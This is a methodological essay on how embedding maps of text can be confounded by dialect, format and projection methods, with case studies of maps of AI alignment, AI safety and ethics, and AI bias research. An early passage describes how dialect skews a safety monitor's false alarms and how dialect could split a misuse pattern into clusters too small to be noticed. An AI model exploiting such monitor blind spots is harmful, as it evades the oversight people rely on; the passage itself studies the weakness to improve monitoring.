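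These reward-model results show that a dialect change can alter the output of a network built on a language model, as many embedding models are. They also give a reason to be careful with embedding results that rest only on rule-generated dialect. But reward models and embedding models learn different tasks, so we can't use a 4-point drop in a reward model to estimate the size of an effect in an embedding model.

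### Uneven errors in a monitoring system

An overall error rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a monitor had LatentGuard's false alarm rates, and 5 percent of harmless messages were in African American English and the rest in the standard dialect. The overall rate would be 4.0 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for standard messages alone. But people writing in African American English would get false alarms at twice the usual rate and receive 10 percent of all false alarms. A monitor with the detection rates of OpenAI's moderation service would instead miss more harmful prompts in African American English, 731 of every 1,000 compared with 700 in the standard dialect.

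A monitor that clusters conversations before anyone reads them could also miss a pattern of misuse if dialect split it into two clusters, each too small to attract attention. This is an inference from the embedding geometry, since none of these studies tested a monitoring system in use.

Retraining can help when the filter is a trained classifier. Kim and colleagues removed NSFW-T's dialect penalty by retraining it on equal shares of all six varieties, without increasing the total amount of data. If the texts have dialect labels, LEACE could erase dialect from their embeddings, but it would also remove some information about subject matter in collections like the patients' questions, where dialect and topic are correlated.

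## Two maps of AI safety research

Newcomers to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, face thousands of papers and forum posts with no agreed division into subfields. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) looked for such a division by embedding the texts and clustering them. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used embeddings to measure whether AI safety and AI ethics research were becoming more alike. The patterns in either paper could come from what researchers study, how and where they write, or both.

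### Five subfields of alignment research

Kirchner and colleagues collected many kinds of text, including books and interview transcripts, but mapped only two sources: 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a curated discussion site for researchers) and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. They embedded the texts with SPECTER, a model trained on scientific papers, using citations to determine which papers belong together.

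They then ran k-means on the embeddings with k = 5. To choose that number, they looked at how the distances within clusters shrank as k rose, and they acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective. After checking who had written the most in each cluster, they gave the clusters provisional labels:

| Label | Subject | Tended to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | AI systems that act in an environment, typically trained by reinforcement learning | arXiv |
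| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | Forum |
| AI governance | The politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI | Forum |
| Value alignment | Learning human preferences and keeping AI systems from acting against them | Forum |

The published cluster sizes, in table order, are 567, 593, 988, 383 and 670. They add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the 2,845 texts from the two sources. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so any percentage based on these sizes is approximate.

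### Where form could enter

SPECTER takes a title and an abstract as input. Forum posts often don't have abstracts, so Kirchner and colleagues used the first two to five paragraphs of each post instead. An abstract usually states a problem, a method and a result, while a post might open with an anecdote, a reply to someone else's post or a note on how confident the author is. The model could therefore receive very different text from a paper and a post on the same subject. The post excerpts can also be longer than an abstract, and length affects similarity in many embedding models. The researchers acknowledge that formatting differences between the two sources bias the embedding.

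In a two-dimensional plot, posts and papers tended to occupy different regions, with a gradual transition between them. The three theoretical clusters came mainly from the forum and the two applied ones mainly from arXiv. If the format of a post shifts its embedding, the map exaggerates the distance between theory and practice. But the map would look much the same if theorists really do post on the forum while people who train models write papers.

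Publication date is also confounded with source. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that a text's position in the plot partly tracked its publication date. Their collection had few papers from after 2019 because they had missed many recent ones, while the number of forum posts kept growing. Recent texts on the map were therefore disproportionately posts, so an apparent change in the field's interests could partly be a change in source.

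The five most prolific authors in the alignment foundations cluster wrote up to 444 of its 988 listed texts, or 45 percent, compared with up to 13 percent in tool alignment. These are upper limits because a text co-written by two of the five counts twice. When so few people write so much of a cluster, their shared subject is hard to separate from their personal styles.

### Testing the two readings

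Kirchner and colleagues argue that their clusters match real subfields, partly because each cluster's most common words fit its label. For example, "reward", "policy" and "robot" are common in the agent alignment cluster, and "neural network", "dataset" and "GPT" in the tool alignment cluster. This is good evidence that the clusters differ in subject, but it can't show that subject produced the split. If forum writers and paper writers cover different subjects, even a split based entirely on format would give each cluster its own vocabulary.

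They also point out that different researchers dominate different clusters, although SPECTER never received the authors' names. Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, who work on robot learning, lead the agent alignment cluster, while Stuart Armstrong and Scott Garrabrant lead the alignment foundations cluster. Researchers differ in writing style and where they publish as well as in specialty, so this pattern could appear whether the clusters reflect topic or style and venue.

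Armstrong's texts provide a more useful test. He has 154 in alignment foundations, 54 in value alignment, 22 in agent alignment and 9 in AI governance. One person's prose probably varies less than his subjects do, so this spread suggests that the clusters reflect subject rather than style, unless his texts in the smaller clusters are mostly formal papers.

The cluster sizes, though flawed, also rule out a pure split by source. The two applied clusters together list 1,160 texts, but the collection had only 707 papers. Even if all 356 surplus entries were papers in those two clusters, the clusters must also contain at least 97 forum posts.

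The argument from stability is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues added 4,621 papers that a classifier had selected as relevant, recomputed the projection, and found that the original clusters still occupied distinct regions. But they kept the old cluster assignments instead of running k-means again. The new papers raised arXiv's share of the collection from 25 to 71 percent, so rerunning k-means could have moved the cluster centers a long way. A split by format would also persist as papers were added, since the new papers have abstracts like the old ones.

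The classifier itself gives better evidence, though its makers built it for another purpose. They trained it only on paper embeddings, to tell alignment papers from other AI papers that the alignment papers cited. Both groups were arXiv papers with abstracts, so it can't have learned the difference between a post and a paper. On unseen papers, it scored a random alignment paper higher than a random cited paper about 75 percent of the time. It also classified forum posts as alignment research and rejected papers on quantum physics. Its success on posts suggests that SPECTER represents alignment similarly in both sources. However, alignment papers may be more essay-like than the technical papers they cite, and the classifier could have learned to recognize essays.

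A direct test would be to cluster the posts and papers separately and check whether the same subjects appear in both. The dataset also contains 420 newsletter summaries of research, which Kirchner and colleagues matched to the original articles. A summary and an abstract of the same article have similar content in different forms, much like the paired court summaries in Fan and colleagues. If k-means usually put each pair in the same cluster, form would have little effect on the clustering. The results of erasing the source with LEACE would be harder to interpret, because source and subject are correlated in this dataset.

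The five labels probably describe real differences in subject, but the distances between clusters and their exact borders are much less reliable. Kirchner and colleagues also caution that similarity within a cluster "does not imply similarity in methodology or underlying research agenda". Papers by a philosopher and a roboticist on learning human values might fall in the same cluster even if neither could use the other's results. A funder who counted the texts in that cluster would learn how much had been written on the subject, but not how many people were pursuing a given approach.

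### Safety and ethics papers grow more alike

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared two fields that often disagree about which risks of AI deserve attention. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability and harm from systems already in use, while AI safety focuses on problems such as robustness, alignment and loss of control. Their ethics collection has 1,775 papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, that began in 2018. Their safety collection has 1,780 papers from an earlier review and from the work of 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers.

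They embedded the papers with SentenceBERT, using mainly titles and abstracts. For each publication year, they averaged the cosine similarity between every safety paper and every ethics paper. This average rose over time. They also compared each year's papers with the average embedding of the whole other field. Safety papers moved toward the ethics average more than ethics papers moved toward the safety average.

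They suggest that the fields may be converging in meaning, but add that AI writing tools may have contributed more recently by making scientific prose more uniform in style, citing work by Kobak and colleagues and by Kousha and Thelwall on the language of academic papers. They treat the embedding analysis as exploratory, report it in a supplement and don't base their main argument on it.

The averaging limits what the trend can show. If the embeddings of n safety papers, u₁ to uₙ, and m ethics papers, v₁ to vₘ, all have length 1, the average similarity over all pairs is the dot product of the two average embeddings:

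(1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ = ū · v̄

Anything that adds a common component to papers in both fields, whether a shared subject or a shared writing style, will therefore raise the result.

To see how uniform prose could do this, suppose every embedding has a subject part and a style part, each with a squared length of 1. Let g be the dot product of two papers' subject parts and s the dot product of their style parts. If subject and style are perpendicular, the cosine similarity is (g + s)/2. At the start, s is 0.2 for any two papers, while g is 0.4 for papers in the same field and 0 for papers in different fields. Either of two changes would triple the similarity between the fields:

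| Change | Between fields | Within each field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Prose becomes more uniform (s rises to 0.6) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Subjects converge (g between fields rises to 0.4) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both changes would make papers from different fields more similar, but they would affect similarity within a field differently. If AI tools make everyone's prose more alike, two safety papers should also become more similar to each other. The published graph compares papers only across fields, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Someone with the same data could add lines for similarity within each field, and could use Liu and Shu's placebo to check whether a change in the length of abstracts affects the results.

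AI tools seem to explain at most part of the increase. They can't account for any increase before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. And if researchers in both fields adopted the tools at a similar rate, ethics papers should have moved toward the safety average about as much as safety papers moved toward the ethics average. Safety papers moved more, which fits better with safety researchers taking up subjects that ethics researchers already studied.

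The rise in similarity could also come from a change in the mix of safety papers collected. The 35 laboratories include the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research organization RAND and the UK AI Security Institute, which was founded only in 2023. Suppose the average similarity to ethics papers is 0.20 for technical safety papers and 0.50 for governance papers. If the share of governance papers grows from 10 to 30 percent, the overall average rises from 0.23 to 0.29, even though neither kind of paper has changed. The rise would reflect a real change in what the field studies if governance research grew that much, but it would be an artifact if the collection just covers governance research better in later years.

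### What "disengagement" measures

To see how the fields treat each other, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the papers and score each on two scales from 1 to 4. *Engagement* is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. *Integration* is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. The four combinations give four modes:

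| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 percent of the 3,536 papers whose full text was available.

The researchers checked the scores by rating 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 random papers from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

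κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which count as only moderate and fair on the scale the researchers cite. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores when they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, which they describe as substantial agreement. But the original values are a better guide to how well a person and the model agree independently, because the researchers had seen the model's arguments when they revised their scores.

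Weak agreement matters more for the small groups than for the finding that most papers are disengaged. If 5 percent of the papers in the disengaged group belonged elsewhere, disengagement would still account for about 91 percent of all papers, but the other three modes would gain 169 papers, more than doubling their total of 163. Comparisons among those modes are therefore much less reliable, including the finding that ethics papers are over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing.

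The scores also can't establish "disengagement," which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields. The scores show only that a paper doesn't discuss those tensions, and a paper on the inner workings of a neural network may have no reason to. The study has no comparison pair, such as two neighboring fields of medicine, that would show whether 95.4 percent is unusually high. Many of the papers it counts as disengaged do mention the other field, but only in passing. In all, 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never refer to the other field.

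### Similar subjects, separate arguments

Average similarity can rise while disengagement remains widespread, because embeddings and engagement scores measure different things. Under the instructions given to GPT-6 Luna, an ethics paper on training language models with human feedback gets the lowest engagement score unless it also addresses the safety field's positions or its relationship to ethics. Yet the paper's abstract would share much of its vocabulary with safety papers on the same technique, so its embedding would probably lie close to theirs. If many ethics researchers took up that technique, average similarity could rise without any more papers counting as engaged.

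Another part of the study shows this kind of overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up a list of risks and remedies for each field, and one of them assigned every paper up to three categories of each from a combined list. The percentages below give the share of a paper's categories that came from the *other* field's list:

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 17% | 28% |
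| Compartmentalized coexistence | 33% | 56% |
| Critical bridging | 39% | 61% |
| Radical confrontation | 30% | 57% |

Even disengaged safety papers drew over a quarter of their categories from ethics. In every mode, safety papers drew a larger share of their categories from ethics than ethics papers drew from safety, which fits the lopsided movement in the embeddings. Nobody checked these category assignments independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

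The bottom row shows why papers can be close on a map and still disagree. Papers that reject the other field's framing use its categories almost as often as papers that try to build bridges, because an author has to discuss a position to attack it. The figure for safety papers is based on only six papers. One ethics paper in this group argues that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. On a map of topics, it might well appear near papers that express those worries. An average over thousands of pairs can't show such disagreements.

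### Maps from citations, terms and co-authors

Other researchers have mapped AI safety without text embeddings. Their methods can't pick up prose style in the same way, but they have confounders of their own:

| Map built from | Two items are close when | Possible confounders |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Their texts get similar vectors | Style, length, source |
| Citations | Citations link them | Reading habits, personal networks, age |
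| Shared terms | They appear in the same abstracts | Jargon, stock phrases |
| Co-authors | They have people or papers in common | Employer, location, friendship |

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a citation map of world science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They chose three areas in advance, which were robustness, interpretability and reward learning (in which a system learns what its goal should be). A keyword search gave them 42 candidate clusters. They read titles and then samples of abstracts, and kept eight of the clusters, with 15,197 papers in total.

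They also found a separate cluster of 1,268 papers that they call a "grab bag". It held philosophical work on AI risk and superintelligence, books about the future of AI and some technical safety research. The map was built from citation links, which contain no prose, and didn't use the forum, so the format of forum posts can't explain why this more speculative writing was separate from most technical work. This supports the idea that the gap Kirchner and colleagues found between theory and practice is at least partly real.

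The two maps also agree on a more specific group of papers. All three reward-learning clusters in Toner and Acharya concern robots or how people teach machines, including by demonstration. Words such as "robot", "demonstration" and "imitation learning" are common in the agent-alignment cluster of the embedding map. The agreement is not fully independent, though, because SPECTER learned from citations, and its embeddings may already reflect which papers cite each other.

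Citation maps have the same limit that Kirchner and colleagues warned about. Toner and Acharya judged that much of the reward-learning research aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users, and so had little to do with safety concerns. Citations linked this work to safety research but didn't show its purpose. A major update in August 2021, before the report came out, also replaced all of the map's clusters, so the researchers had to list the nearest equivalents in the new version.

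*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, maps research by shared terms. Software counted which terms occurred together in titles and abstracts, keeping only terms that appeared at least ten times. The terms formed four clusters: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a system fail). This kind of map is easier to check than one made from embeddings because a reader can see which words connect two regions.

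Social concerns were also separate from technical methods in this collection, which excluded forum posts. This is more evidence that the division doesn't depend on the forum's format. It may still partly reflect genre, since papers that discuss trust and accountability use different stock phrases from papers that report experiments. The search terms also shaped the result. The 2025 review looked for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find a lot of work on robustness, much of which Kirchner and colleagues would not have counted as alignment research.

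The closest comparison for the relationship between safety and ethics is the map of collaboration in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by Roytburg and Miller (2025), who analyzed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They labeled each paper by its keywords and each author by the keywords of all their papers. In the network of authors, 83.1 percent of ties joined two people in the same field. In the network of papers, where a tie means a shared author, the figure was 71.2 percent.

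These results fit the low engagement that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found, but the 83.1 percent needs qualification. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' ties and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' ties stayed within their field. Those two figures produce exactly 83.1 percent overall if every tie joins people from only those two groups. The calculation therefore seems to have left out the 2,328 authors with a mixed record, or assigned each of them to one side. They make up 51 percent of the network's authors and are the most likely to connect the fields.

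Part of the result also comes from how the labels were assigned. Co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords count toward both of their labels. Someone with only two papers in the collection will therefore often get the same label as a co-author, whatever either thinks about the other field. Roytburg and Miller tested for significance by shuffling the labels among authors, which removes this link and so makes the real network look more divided by comparison.

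Another of their measures shows a smaller gap. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of pairs of safety and ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. The fields are separate, but perhaps less starkly than one would conclude from the 83.1 percent figure. None of this contradicts the rise in embedding similarity, because people can study the same subject without working together.

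Citation maps have become less useful as an independent check on embeddings. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which now publishes CSET's map, changed its method in December 2025. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying clusters, the software now combines citation links with the similarity of titles and abstracts, as measured by a multilingual embedding model. It then groups papers that have many connections to each other and few to other papers, and a language model writes each group's title and summary.

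Users can filter the map for AI safety, which shows clusters where at least 10 percent of recent papers concern the subject. The map's developers say in ETO's *Documentation* that a cluster may represent a topic, but also a shared language or ties between colleagues. Adding text similarity may help place papers with few citations, such as very recent ones. But it can also introduce the confounders of embeddings, including language, which separated the Swiss court summaries in Fan and colleagues. Checking an embedding map of AI safety against citations now requires a map built from citation links alone.

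## Projection and cluster scores in a map of AI bias research

The steps after embedding can also create or exaggerate groups. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, describe these steps for their map in enough detail to check them. They collected 692 papers on bias in AI and assigned each one by hand to one of five domains: general fairness (319 papers), language models (151), health (115), recommender systems (69) and methods based on graphs, or networks of linked items (38). Their main finding is about who writes this research. For example, 58.3 percent of the papers on general fairness had first authors based in the United States. That figure doesn't depend on embeddings, but the researchers also clustered the papers' abstracts and took the clusters as evidence that their five domains are real themes.

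They embedded each abstract with MPNet, which gives 768 numbers per text, projected the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, and ran HDBSCAN on the resulting points. HDBSCAN found four clusters and left out eight papers as noise.

### How UMAP arranges the points

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018), tries to keep each text near its closest neighbors. It works in four steps:

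1. **Neighbors.** The software lists each text's nearest neighbors in the original space, 15 by default.
2. **Rescaling.** For each text, it subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbor from all the distances on the list and divides by a scale chosen for that text. It then converts the results to weights, with 1 for the nearest neighbor and less for the others.
3. **Merging.** Two texts can give each other different weights, so the software combines these into one weight per pair. Pairs that appear on neither text's list get zero. The result is a neighbor graph.
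4. **Layout.** The software places the points in two dimensions and moves them step by step, pulling together pairs with high weights and pushing others apart, until the plot matches the graph as closely as it can.

The rescaling makes the size of a group in the plot unreliable. The gaps between groups are unreliable too, since a pair gets zero weight whether the two texts just missed each other's lists or have nothing in common. In *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Life Cycle Assessment*, Mensikova, Rizzo and Hinkelman (2026) map 209 abstracts and warn against reading the gap between one isolated cluster and the others as a meaningful distance.

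### How HDBSCAN finds clusters

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions with sparse space between them, and it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. According to the hdbscan documentation's *How HDBSCAN Works*, it first measures how isolated each point is by its *core distance*, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor. It then replaces the distance between two points a and b with the largest of three numbers:

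max( core(a), core(b), d(a, b) )

This moves isolated points away from everything else, so a few stray points can't connect two clusters. HDBSCAN then links all the points with the shortest possible set of links and removes the links one by one, longest first, splitting the points into smaller and smaller groups. If a group that splits off has fewer than the minimum number of papers, which Shrestha and colleagues set at 20, HDBSCAN treats its points as dropping out of the cluster.

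HDBSCAN chooses among large and small groups by giving each one a stability score. Each point contributes 1/(distance at which it leaves the group) minus 1/(distance at which the group first formed). Say 50 papers separate from the rest at a distance of 2 and split into two groups of 25 at a distance of 1. The large group's stability is 50 × (1 - 0.5) = 25. If the papers in each half stay together down to a distance of 0.5, the combined stability of the halves is 50 × (2 - 1) = 50, and HDBSCAN keeps them as two clusters. If they stay together only down to 0.8, the combined stability is 12.5, and HDBSCAN keeps the large group. HDBSCAN labels points outside the chosen clusters as noise.

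The number of clusters therefore depends on how tightly UMAP packs the points.

### What the scores compare

The *silhouette score* measures how well separated a set of groups is. For a single point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is:

s = (b - a) / max(a, b)

A point with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6, and a point equally far from both groups scores 0. A map's score is the average of its points' scores and can range from -1 to 1.

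Shrestha and colleagues report two silhouette scores and an adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two groupings agree:

| Score | Value | What it compares | What the researchers used it to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette of the domains | 0.256 | Distances in the plot within and between the five hand-assigned domains | Embedding model and UMAP settings |
| Silhouette of the clusters | 0.685 | Distances in the plot within and between the four HDBSCAN clusters, without noise points | HDBSCAN settings |
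| Adjusted Rand index | 0.53 | The clusters and the hand-assigned domains | Nothing |

Neither silhouette score was computed from the original 768-dimensional embeddings. The higher one, 0.685, is also circular, because HDBSCAN drew its boundaries along gaps that UMAP had created, and the score measured how wide those gaps were. The researchers also tried 20 combinations of HDBSCAN settings and kept the one with the highest score. Any plot with clear gaps would score well, whatever caused them, yet the researchers take 0.685 as confirmation that the clusters are coherent. The human-assigned domains scored only 0.256 on the same plot.

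Even the score of 0.256 comes from the best of 60 projections. The researchers tried 20 combinations of UMAP settings with each of three embedding models and kept the projection that best separated their domains. If 60 equally good projections had scores that varied independently by chance, the best would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. The chosen settings were 30 neighbors and a minimum distance of zero between points. UMAP's developers recommend the same values in their documentation page *Using UMAP for Clustering*, partly because a low minimum distance separates clusters more cleanly.

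The adjusted Rand index is the most informative of the three scores because it compares the clusters with human judgments. HDBSCAN never received the domain labels, but Shrestha and colleagues had used them to select the plot that it clustered. The agreement between clusters and labels is therefore not fully independent, although they state that the labels played no part in the clustering.

They also repeated the analysis with UMAP's default settings, which produced three clusters instead of four and lowered the index to 0.36. That is still well above chance, so the abstracts' embeddings contain information about the domains. But the number of clusters and much of the agreement depended on the settings, and the second run still used MPNet, which the researchers had chosen with the help of the labels.

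Some conclusions about particular domains are weaker still. In the four-cluster version, 87.0 percent of health papers fell into one cluster, while the papers on graph-based methods were scattered. Shrestha and colleagues infer that graph-based fairness is a method used across many areas rather than an area of its own. But a separate cluster needed at least 20 papers, more than half of the 38 on graph-based methods. Shrestha and colleagues also describe general fairness as cutting across all four clusters, although 80.6 percent of its papers were in one cluster and only about 12 were in another. With the default settings, 90.0 percent were in one cluster.

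*ASTRA* (2026), a map of institutions that combine art and technology, also scores its clusters after UMAP, using a formula that gives the silhouette the largest weight.

### How a weak split can look strong

t-SNE, an older projection method related to UMAP, shows most clearly why a plot can overstate separation. For each text i, it converts squared distances into probabilities that i would pick each other text j as a neighbor:

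p(j | i) = exp(-d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(-d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

Here σᵢ is a scale that t-SNE sets separately for each text. The algorithm then arranges the points so that probabilities calculated in a similar way from the plot match these. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so neither the probabilities nor the plot changes.

If two groups of texts have a squared distance of 0.2 between texts in the same group and 2 between texts in different groups, the silhouette score is (√2 - √0.2)/√2 = 0.68. Adding 10 to every squared distance gives 10.2 and 12, which lowers the silhouette score to 0.08, but t-SNE would still draw the same map.

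Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data whose own score is arbitrarily close to 0. UMAP doesn't share this property exactly, but when they gave it measurements on individual cells and an altered version with much weaker separation, it drew similar clusters for both, though in different positions.

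Whether this is a fault depends on what the added distance represents. If every abstract has its own quirks of wording, they add roughly the same amount to all distances, and a method that ignores this added amount shows the groups more clearly, a benefit Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. But a small, consistent difference in format can also determine which texts are nearest neighbors, and the plot would then magnify its effect.

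An audit of data on khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept records, shows how this can happen. Contreras (2026), in *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, described 619 khipus with 27 numerical features each, then applied UMAP and HDBSCAN. The three resulting clusters had a silhouette score of 0.817 in the plot but only 0.062 in the original 27 dimensions.

Contreras then shuffled each feature separately among the khipus, which destroys any real relationship between features, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. About 16 percent of the shuffled datasets scored at least 0.817 in the plot. In the original dimensions, the shuffled data averaged 0.259, higher than the real khipus' score. But artificial data with the same averages and correlations and bell-shaped features never reached 0.817 in the plot. Contreras attributes this difference to the real features' skewed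 values and many zeros, which shuffling preserves.

The clusters reflected how people had documented the khipus. In the largest cluster, most cords had a recorded twist in one direction. In the second largest, most had an unspecified twist, and in the smallest, none had a recorded direction. A simple model given only the completeness of each record predicted the cluster correctly for 91.4 percent of khipus, compared with 71.6 percent for always guessing the largest cluster. Contreras had interpreted the clusters as types of khipu in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew that interpretation.

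An analyst could run a similar check on a map of texts by shuffling each coordinate of the embeddings among the texts and repeating every later step, including the search for the best settings. If the shuffled embeddings often scored near 0.685, that score would be little evidence of clusters in the real abstracts. McInnes and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP can find structure in noise, especially in small samples, and 692 abstracts is a fairly small collection.

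Projection can also hide groups. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall average. That point became the nearest neighbor of most of the others, and t-SNE no longer showed two groups. Adding 220 deliberately placed points to embeddings of 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics could halve the topics' silhouette score in the plot. UMAP was less sensitive to a single point. Hubs, such as the long reports in the earlier example, could have a similar effect unintentionally.

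### The dispute over distorted distances

The main critics of these plots are biologists who study single cells. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors in the plot with its 30 nearest in the original data. On average, fewer than half of the neighbors appeared in both lists. Within groups of cells that were about equally far apart in the original data, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest was 4 to 200 times as large in the plot.

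They also merged two collections of cells using two different methods. Both methods mixed the collections to a similar degree in the merged data, but in the UMAP plots one result looked well mixed and the other looked separate. An analyst who colors a text map by source could be misled in the same way, and should also count how many of each text's neighbors in the original space come from its own source.

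Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that preserving distances is the wrong standard. They reanalyzed three of the datasets and found that classifying cells by their neighbors in a t-SNE or UMAP plot was over 90 percent accurate, compared with under 62 percent for a plot of the two directions of greatest variance. Cell types also had much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. Lause and colleagues see this as a sign that distances in the original data show real groups poorly. Because the cell types had been assigned by clustering, the researchers repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

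UMAP's developers give an example in which projection clearly helps clustering. When they ran HDBSCAN on images of handwritten digits reduced to 50 dimensions, it assigned only 17 percent of the images to clusters. After UMAP, it assigned 99 percent, and the clusters matched the true digits with an adjusted Rand index of 0.92. HDBSCAN needs dense regions, and points in many dimensions are usually too spread out to form them. Shrestha and colleagues give a similar reason for clustering the plot instead of the original embeddings.

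Results on text are mixed. *A Manifold-Aware Topic Modeling Approach via Rank-Based Prototypes* (2026) compares two versions of a clustering method with and without UMAP. For one version, UMAP improved the clusters of newsgroup posts and news articles. For the other, it lowered purity on the news articles and harmed the results more on research abstracts, whose seven broad categories were already well separated.

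The critics and defenders disagree about whether to make these plots at all, but both advise against using them for quantitative analysis. Lause and colleagues recommend using a plot to form hypotheses and then testing those in the original data by other means. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues take a similar position in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review whose 21 authors include UMAP's lead developer. They note that plots have exposed clusters of retracted papers among research abstracts, as well as errors such as duplicated samples. A plot can therefore help an analyst discover a confounder.

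Calculating the silhouette score in the original 768-dimensional space would remove the circularity, but a low score there doesn't prove that the clusters are false. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) points out that projection methods work with neighborhoods whose size the analyst chooses, while the original distances don't depend on that size. Labels that weren't used to build the map are better evidence of whether the clusters are real.

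### Measuring what clusters reveal about source

Any map can be checked for source using its cluster assignments and a record of where each text came from. Suppose a map has 100 forum posts and 100 papers in two clusters. Cluster A contains 80 posts and 20 papers, and cluster B contains 20 posts and 80 papers. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing a text's cluster c reduces uncertainty about its source s:

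I = Σ p(c, s) log₂ [ p(c, s) / (p(c) p(s)) ]

Each cluster and each source has probability 0.5, so the calculation is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.28 bits. The maximum here is 1 bit, reached when the clusters separate the sources perfectly. With 0.28 bits, someone guessing a text's source from its cluster would be right 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without knowing the cluster.

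Small clusters produce some mutual information by chance. If the same 200 texts were in 25 clusters of eight, assigning source labels at random would give about 0.09 bits on average. The analyst should therefore shuffle the source labels many times and compare the real value with the values from the shuffled labels.

A value of 0.28 bits doesn't prove that the split is an artifact, because the two sources may cover different topics. Repeating the calculation within each topic helps to tell the difference. Both of these imaginary maps have the same totals, but in one the clusters follow topic and in the other they follow format:

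| What the clusters follow | Topic | Posts in A / B | Papers in A / B | Bits about source within topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Theory | 80 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 0 |
| Topic | Applied work | 0 / 20 | 0 / 80 | 0 |
| Format | Theory | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 0.28 |
| Format | Applied work | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 0.28 |

People who have read the texts have to assign the topic labels, because labels derived from the clusters would make the test circular. The labels also have to be fairly specific. If theoretical posts were mostly about decision theory and theoretical papers mostly about game theory, the topic of a text labeled "theory" would still partly indicate its source, even if format had no effect.

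Kirchner and colleagues' map of alignment research is an obvious candidate for this test because it includes both forum posts and papers. The map of bias research is another, because Shrestha and colleagues have published their data. Medical journals often require abstracts with fixed headings such as "Methods" and "Results", which are less common in computer science. This could be one reason health papers clustered together so well. Comparing health papers with and without such headings would show whether the format affects which cluster they join.

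### Rewriting texts and rerunning the map

Matched rewriting tests the effect of style more directly. The analyst takes a sample of posts, rewrites each one as an abstract with the same claims and about the same length, and checks whether it changes cluster. The reverse test rewrites papers as posts. As a control, the analyst also paraphrases each post without changing its format, because any rewriting can move an embedding and a language model may add its own recognizable style. If 40 of 100 posts change cluster when rewritten as abstracts but only 5 do when paraphrased as posts, format accounts for about 35 of the 40 changes. Someone has to check that the rewrites kept the hedges and other details that affect meaning.

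An analyst can assign a rewritten text to the most common cluster among its nearest neighbors in the original embedding space, leaving out the text it came from. Adding the rewritten text to the existing UMAP plot would be less reliable. When Chari and Pachter projected evenly scattered random points onto a UMAP plot fitted to cell data, the points took on a structure like that of the cells.

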